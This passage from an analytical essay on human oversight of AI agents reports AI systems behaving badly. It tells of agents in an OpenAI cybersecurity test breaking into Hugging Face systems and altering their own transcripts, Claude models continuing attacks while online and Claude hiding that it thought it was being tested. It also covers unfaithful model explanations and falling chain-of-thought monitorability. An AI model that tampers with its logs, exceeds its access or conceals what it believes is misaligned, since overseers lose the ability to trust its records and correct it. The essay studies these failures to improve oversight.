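The mistake about the internet connection is a case of understanding that neither company ever had, since nobody at either one knew that the machines were online. Some transcripts contained signs of the connection, but nobody had read them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had relied largely on the configuration of the test environment and generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. Reviewers who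 read a random 10% of the transcripts would have had about an even chance of seeing at least one of the seven runs, and those who read 1% would have had about a 7% chance. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify before every test that the environment is sealed, which is the right kind of remedy for a problem nobody knew about.

The third correction is about explaining an agent's behaviour. Anthropic had a record of every action the models took and their written reasoning, but still changed its mind about why they had acted that way. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. By September it had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". When researchers reran the most serious case with clearer signs that the setting was real, the model mostly carried on. They looked for a single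 cause in its training but did not find one. A complete log can therefore show what an agent did without explaining why the agent did it. Few customers could run such experiments, and none could examine how Anthropic trained the model.

Anthropic also had information that it did not use well. Its models learn partly by practising in simulated tasks, and by spring 2026 the company was producing these tasks faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of those in use. Anthropic found that some automated warnings had reached the right people, but human reviewers dismissed them as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

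These are Anthropic's own accounts of its mistakes, and the first described its models' behaviour more favourably than the evidence justified. The later ones are more believable because they are less flattering. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to transcripts and staff. The tests were also unusual because the models had instructions to attack something, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But an organisation can give an agent more access than it realises in ordinary use too. Anthropic had full transcripts, expert staff and a company-wide security drive that had begun in April, yet the open connection went unnoticed for months, including by those it affected. A typical buyer of agents has much less to work with and might not learn of a problem until someone affected complains.

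## What the evidence predicts about oversight of AI agents

Oversight is the ability of responsible people to see what a system does, judge it, and correct or stop it. The evidence from older systems, experiments and surveys supports five predictions about how oversight of AI agents will fail. None of these failures requires the agents to be malicious or especially inaccurate. But much of the evidence concerns software that followed fixed rules, such as payroll systems, so the predictions depend on how closely AI agents resemble that software.

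### Reviewers who no longer do the work will catch fewer errors

Under a common plan, agents decide cases and staff check a sample. Bainbridge's argument about plant operators suggests that the checking may get worse, because reviewers get little of the practice and feedback that keep their knowledge fresh. New staff who start as reviewers never gain that knowledge. In the programming experiment, people found more of the planted errors in code they had written than in code they had never seen.

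*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing an AI agent. The participants tested the code and looked at its results, but didn't make the specific check that would have revealed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. A manager therefore can't judge how good a review is by asking reviewers how sure they are.

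The evidence for this prediction is moderately strong for people who have never done the work. It is weak for experienced staff, because the two main studies of doctors who had used AI in colonoscopies disagree about whether the doctors lost skill. An agency could test the prediction by randomly assigning some staff to keep deciding a few cases by hand and others only to review, and slipping cases with known errors into the ordinary queue. If both groups caught the same share of the errors after two years, the prediction would be wrong.

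### How long a fault can last

Suppose an agency's agents make 40,000 decisions a day, staff review a random 3% of them, and a fault affects 1 decision in 5,000.

1. The agents make 8 wrong decisions a day (40,000 ÷ 5,000).
2. Staff review 1,200 decisions a day. On average these include 0.24 of the wrong ones, or about one every four days.
3. If reviewers recognise a quarter of the faulty cases they see, they catch 0.06 a day, or one every 17 days.
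4. By then the agents have made about 133 wrong decisions.

| Share of faulty cases that reviewers recognise | Average time to detection | Wrong decisions by then |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 35 days | 278 |
| 25% | 17 days | 133 |
| 60% | 7 days | 56 |

These are averages. At 25%, there is about a one in six chance that the fault lasts more than 30 days.

The number of wrong decisions made before reviewers find the fault is 1 ÷ (share reviewed × share recognised), so it does not depend on how rare the fault is. A fault ten times rarer would take 167 days to find but would still produce about 133 wrong decisions. Reviewers who recognise 25% of the wrong decisions they check would have to check 2,880 decisions a day to do as well as reviewers who recognise 60% and check 1,200.

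Few real recognition rates are available. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports that in three experiments, the human member of a research team detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by one group of agents. These rates may understate what the person could recognise, because other agents were also catching errors. Accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much review an agency needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

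The calculation is optimistic, partly because it assumes that reviewers have the same chance of recognising every fault. If they always recognise a quarter of the types of fault and never the rest, the faults they recognise last about four days and the others last until someone outside the review team notices.

It also assumes that recognising one case is enough to stop the fault. Suppose reviewers wrongly flag 1% of the sound decisions they see. Their supervisor then gets 12 false alarms a day and one real alarm every 17 days, so a supervisor who dismissed every flag would be right about 99.5% of the time.

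### Agents will keep applying old policy after the rules change

An agent can learn a policy from its written instructions, documents it searches, notes on earlier cases and its training. When a legislature amends the law, somebody has to find and update each of these, just as the programmer in the invented benefit example had to find both copies of the earnings limit. Such changes are easy to miss. In Australia, two agencies discussed the new wording of a law but still missed the change, and welfare payments were cancelled unlawfully.

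There is little direct evidence about agents. *Skills for the future software profession* (Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray, 2026) summarises two meetings of researchers and software practitioners. Participants raised the long-term upkeep of the files that describe a project's purpose to agents. The paper also warns that specifications AI has inferred from a program may stop matching the program as it changes. These are expert impressions, and nobody appears to have measured how often working agents apply a rule that has been replaced.

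The prediction could easily be wrong, because an agent that reads the current statute for every case could apply an amendment on the day it takes effect, which no COBOL program could do. For now, there is strong evidence that institutions fail to update every copy of a rule, but only weak evidence that this will affect agents as much as it affected older software.

To test this, an organisation needs cases that the old and new rules decide differently, such as that of the claimant who earned £250, £190, £210 and £190. It should run them through the whole process, including any later debt notices, as soon as the law changes. The prediction would be wrong if agents in most organisations gave the new answer without anyone tracing every copy of the rule.

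### Organisations will dismiss complaints because the records look authoritative

Someone who complains about an AI agent's decision may have only their own account, while the organisation will have a time-stamped log and a fluent explanation. Postmasters faced a similar imbalance with Horizon, though its records were much less detailed than an agent's.

A detailed record can still be false. In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes an investigation by the evaluator METR, which found that the agents had researched how to "spoof, edit, or delete their own transcripts". METR found successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. All were small, but METR could not rule out better ones that it had missed. Agents in a benefits office have less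 reason to alter their transcripts than agents in a hacking test who believe a scorer will read theirs. Still, complaints staff would normally treat a benefits agent's transcript as an impartial record.

Complaints can also warn of errors sooner than review does. In the example above, 8 people a day receive a wrong decision. If one in 20 of them complains, the first complaint arrives after two or three days and about 20 wrong decisions, compared with 17 days and 133 wrong decisions for the reviewers. However, it will arrive alongside unfounded complaints, and staff have to be willing to investigate it.

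The historical support for this prediction is strong, since Horizon, Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS all stayed in use after people disputed their results. The support is moderate for agents, because a good log could also help a complainant prove that the agent ignored a document. An outside reviewer could decide a sample of rejected complaints again from the original evidence, without seeing the agent's log or explanation. If the reviewer also rejected nearly all of them, the organisation probably had good reasons for rejecting them.

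### Suppliers will hold the knowledge needed to investigate

The prediction with the strongest support is that suppliers will hold much of the evidence an investigator might want. Fujitsu held Horizon's error log, and the suppliers of AI agents hold even more, including the training data, the model's internals and often its full written reasoning, called the chain of thought.

In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) examined what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish about whether people can monitor their models by reading the models' chain of thought. They looked for five indicators, such as whether the text reflects the model's actual computation and how much harmful behaviour a monitor misses. Each indicator had been reported by at least one company, but no company had reported all five. Developers have reasons to keep the raw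 text private, since competitors could train models on it and it sometimes includes dangerous information. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend giving access only to qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers, which would exclude a typical business customer.

Even a supplier can lose the means to investigate. Henry quotes METR as saying that it could not query the main model in the Hugging Face incident, and that OpenAI said its own researchers could not either.

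Customers can still learn a good deal on their own. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that investigates a model's odd behaviour by editing the prompt and running it again. A full investigation costs $1 to $2. In one case, the model Gemma misdescribed the range of a short random-number program in 26 of 30 runs. When the system renamed the program's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 runs. Gemma had relied on the names instead of following the arithmetic.

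A customer could do the same with its own agent if the supplier still offers that version of the model. This would show which words in a case file changed the decision, but not how training produced that tendency. The prediction would be wrong if customers regularly established the causes of serious incidents, to an independent investigator's satisfaction, without private information from the supplier.

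### The loss will stay hidden until a shock or a change

Staff can operate a system every day without using the knowledge needed to change or check it. In Storey's account, a team "doesn't realize what understanding they're losing until it's gone". The US states that used COBOL paid benefits about as promptly as other states until the pandemic changed the rules and the number of claims.

The prediction could be impossible to disprove, because anyone can interpret a year without visible problems as hidden loss of understanding. To test it, a researcher would have to measure understanding before a real change in the law or the agent. Staff at several offices could explain randomly chosen decisions and predict how a proposed amendment would alter them. The prediction would be wrong if the offices with low scores handled the real change as well as the others, or if their ordinary performance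 had already been visibly worse.

The evidence for this is moderate. In Canada, the pay backlog more than doubled in the year before Phoenix launched, so anyone who looked at the figures could see the loss of experienced advisers. Programmers who used an agent also rated their own understanding lower than did those who had written more of the code. People sometimes recognize the gaps in their own understanding, though their managers may not ask about them.

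### How agents differ from older software

Unlike a COBOL program, an AI agent can answer questions about why it refused a claim, keep a log of its actions, and write documentation as it works. An institution might then be able to ask the agent for knowledge that its staff no longer have. Success depends largely on whether the agent's explanations are faithful, meaning that they reflect what actually produced the decision.

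Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, devised a test of this. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model then predicts what the first will answer about a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If the explanation is faithful, the prediction should improve. They score the improvement as a share of the largest one possible:

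gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If predictions improve from 80% correct to 86%, for example, the gain is 0.06 ÷ 0.20, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models, even stronger ones. But 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong.

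In one test, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a vehicle hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. An official who read only the first answer would have wrongly concluded that the model was following a neutral rule.

These results mean that an agent's explanation gives a benefits office useful evidence but a poor basis for rejecting an appeal. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a model can produce different answers and explanations when given the same input twice. An appeal panel that asks an agent to repeat its reasoning might therefore get a different reason.

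The reasoning that a model writes before its answer may be getting less useful for oversight. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite reporting that it had "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" and could do many more tasks without any written reasoning.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates this activity into text. The tool helped the researchers find cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so. Investigators could not do anything similar with a COBOL program or a human caseworker.

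However, Karvonen and colleagues tested that kind of tool and two others, and none helped an AI system predict whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. The outputs usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. In cases where the edit mattered, the translation tool's output explicitly stated the cause only 0.6% of the time. Someone appealing a decision needs that connection. When the researchers trained models on the results of their experiments, the models became better at predicting their own behaviour, including in situations unlike those in their training, so explanations may improve.

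The companies that build the models do not fully understand them either. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team historically aimed to explain the mechanisms of neural networks completely. It now gives more attention to safety work that could be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because more of a model's thinking may not appear in its written reasoning. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. Cammarata is more hopeful and argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can now understand most of the individual units in even very large models, though he calls this a working hypothesis.

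Even if he is right, an agency would still struggle to trace an agent's decisions to the law. A traceability register can link each written instruction to a section of an Act, but an agent's behaviour also depends on tendencies that nobody wrote down. Nobody instructed Gemma to misread a program whose inputs had certain names, so a complete register of its instructions would have missed the problem. An agency can reduce this difficulty by keeping the legal calculation in ordinary code and using the agent for tasks such as reading documents. For the tasks the agent still does, the agency needs test cases with answers that lawyers have worked out independently.

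An agency would have to run those tests often, because suppliers replace models within months. Davies and Bearman cover disclosures up to mid-October 2026 and discuss Claude Mythos 5.1. By 3 December, Lindsey was writing about Claude Mythos 5.2, which he says is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. What staff learned about the old version may not apply to the new one, whereas maintainers of a COBOL program had decades to learn its peculiarities. But frequent replacements also give the agency regular chances to discover that nobody can tell whether the agent is right.

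### Whether AI can hold the technical knowledge

Roychoudhury and colleagues propose a division of labour in which agents hold the software engineering knowledge and people hold the knowledge of the organisation and its goals. People would decide what the system is for and judge whether its specifications express that purpose correctly. The proposal is attractive because AI can already read more code than any team, and a benefits expert may never have needed to know how a payment program works.

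Storey urges teams to "resist the automation of understanding". She accepts handing a limited task, such as checking spelling, to a tool, but objects to AI producing explanations that give a team the appearance of understanding. Her remedies include meetings in which developers explain code they did not write, and having an agent rebuild a feature in a different way so that people can learn from comparing the two versions.

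Roychoudhury and colleagues also want people to preserve their understanding of a system's design, and would hold programmers responsible for the code that agents write. The two sides disagree mainly about how much technical knowledge a person needs to judge whether a system serves its purpose.

Checking a known case may require very little understanding of the software. A welfare lawyer can work out that a claimant is owed £320 without seeing any code, and Australian charities recognised Robodebt's central error in the same way. Deciding which cases to check is harder. A lawyer who does not know that a second program calculates debts has no reason to test it. She could ask an AI system to list everything an amendment affects, but then she depends on the list being complete.

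Dividing knowledge between groups also means that they have to communicate. Before Australia's unlawful welfare cancellations, the lawyers and the policy staff each knew half of the problem, but neither group combined the two halves. An AI system that had read both the Act and the code might well have done so. The division is therefore most promising when people on the legal side can test what the AI tells them, and riskiest when none of them knows enough to ask about an unusual case.

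### Ben Green's criticism of human review

Many laws and policies try to make automated decisions safe by requiring a person to oversee them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021, revised 2022) surveys 41 such policies and argues that they have two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do the checking the policies expect of them. Second, the promise of human review makes a faulty system seem acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm it causes.

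The agency in the worked example could truthfully tell a court that trained staff review 1,200 decisions a day, even though those staff would take an average of 17 days to notice the fault.

One objection is that the evidence is too artificial to support such a general conclusion. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most empirical research on oversight uses controlled and mostly artificial tasks. Green also discussed evidence of staff overriding many of an algorithm's errors. In Michigan, fraud findings that involved staff were wrong less often than those MiDAS made alone. Human review can evidently help, but how much probably depends on whether reviewers have the time, evidence and authority to disagree.

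Others accept that people often miss errors but want to change how people supervise agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs cannot reliably catch agents' errors, and that people need to supervise agents while they work. *Looks Fine to Me* recommends helping people recognise when the evidence they have cannot support their conclusion. Both ideas are plausible, but supervising agents while they work would be expensive at 40,000 decisions a day.

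Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without democratic approval. This would rightly shift the burden of proof to the agency. If it had to publish how well its reviewers caught planted errors, it could not defend its oversight merely by saying that it employed reviewers.

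Institutional review can also make a bad system look legitimate. Ministers defended Robodebt by citing a report from an independent Ombudsman whom officials had misled. Approval before adoption would go out of date if the supplier replaced the model a few months later. Green's proposal would work better for AI agents if agencies had to repeat their tests after each major change and disclose unfavourable legal advice to the people approving the system.

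### Rules that require people to show understanding

Another approach is to make people show that they understand what AI produced for them. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying this for its 2027 meeting. Its *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The organisers feared talks by authors who "cannot answer basic questions about their paper".

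STOC requires each submission to include a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author appears and explains the work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, authors may use AI to prepare the slides and organise the talk, but a person has to present it. Reviewers do not have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. STOC's *Call for Papers* also limits each author to five submissions, requires the listed authors to be human, and makes them responsible for the work.

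The organisers of FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, have chosen a lighter rule. Authors may now use AI to create content if they disclose it properly and take full responsibility (Jacobs, Gama et al., 2026, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*), which they can do without understanding their own paper.

STOC's rule requires more, but a video is a fairly weak test. An author can rehearse a script that AI helped to write, and nobody can interrupt with a question. For Naur, understanding included being able to answer questions and respond to new demands, which a prepared talk does not show. Checking the videos is at least feasible. STOC lists 1,665 submissions, about twice the usual number. If each video lasts 25 minutes, watching all of them once would take about 700 hours, or seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members.

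The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, and perhaps many more without the new policies, so the rules did not prevent a surge. Nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without them. STOC calls the policies experiments and will not announce its decisions until February 2027, so it is too early to say whether the videos help identify authors who do not understand their work.

The requirement might help even if reviewers watch few of the videos. Authors who know they will have to explain a proof may study it more carefully, as people in the memory experiments did when they expected a test.

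Before renewing its approval of an AI agent, a public agency could ask the responsible official to explain several of the agent's decisions, chosen at random, to an outside expert without using AI. The expert would ask follow-up questions, include a decision with a known error, and ask how the decisions would change if the law changed. The official would need time to prepare, and failing would need a consequence, such as stopping the agent from making decisions until someone could pass.

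Such an examination would help most where an institution has lost understanding or never had it. It would have done much less to stop Robodebt, because the lawyers who first questioned the scheme could easily have passed the examination but had no power to end the scheme.
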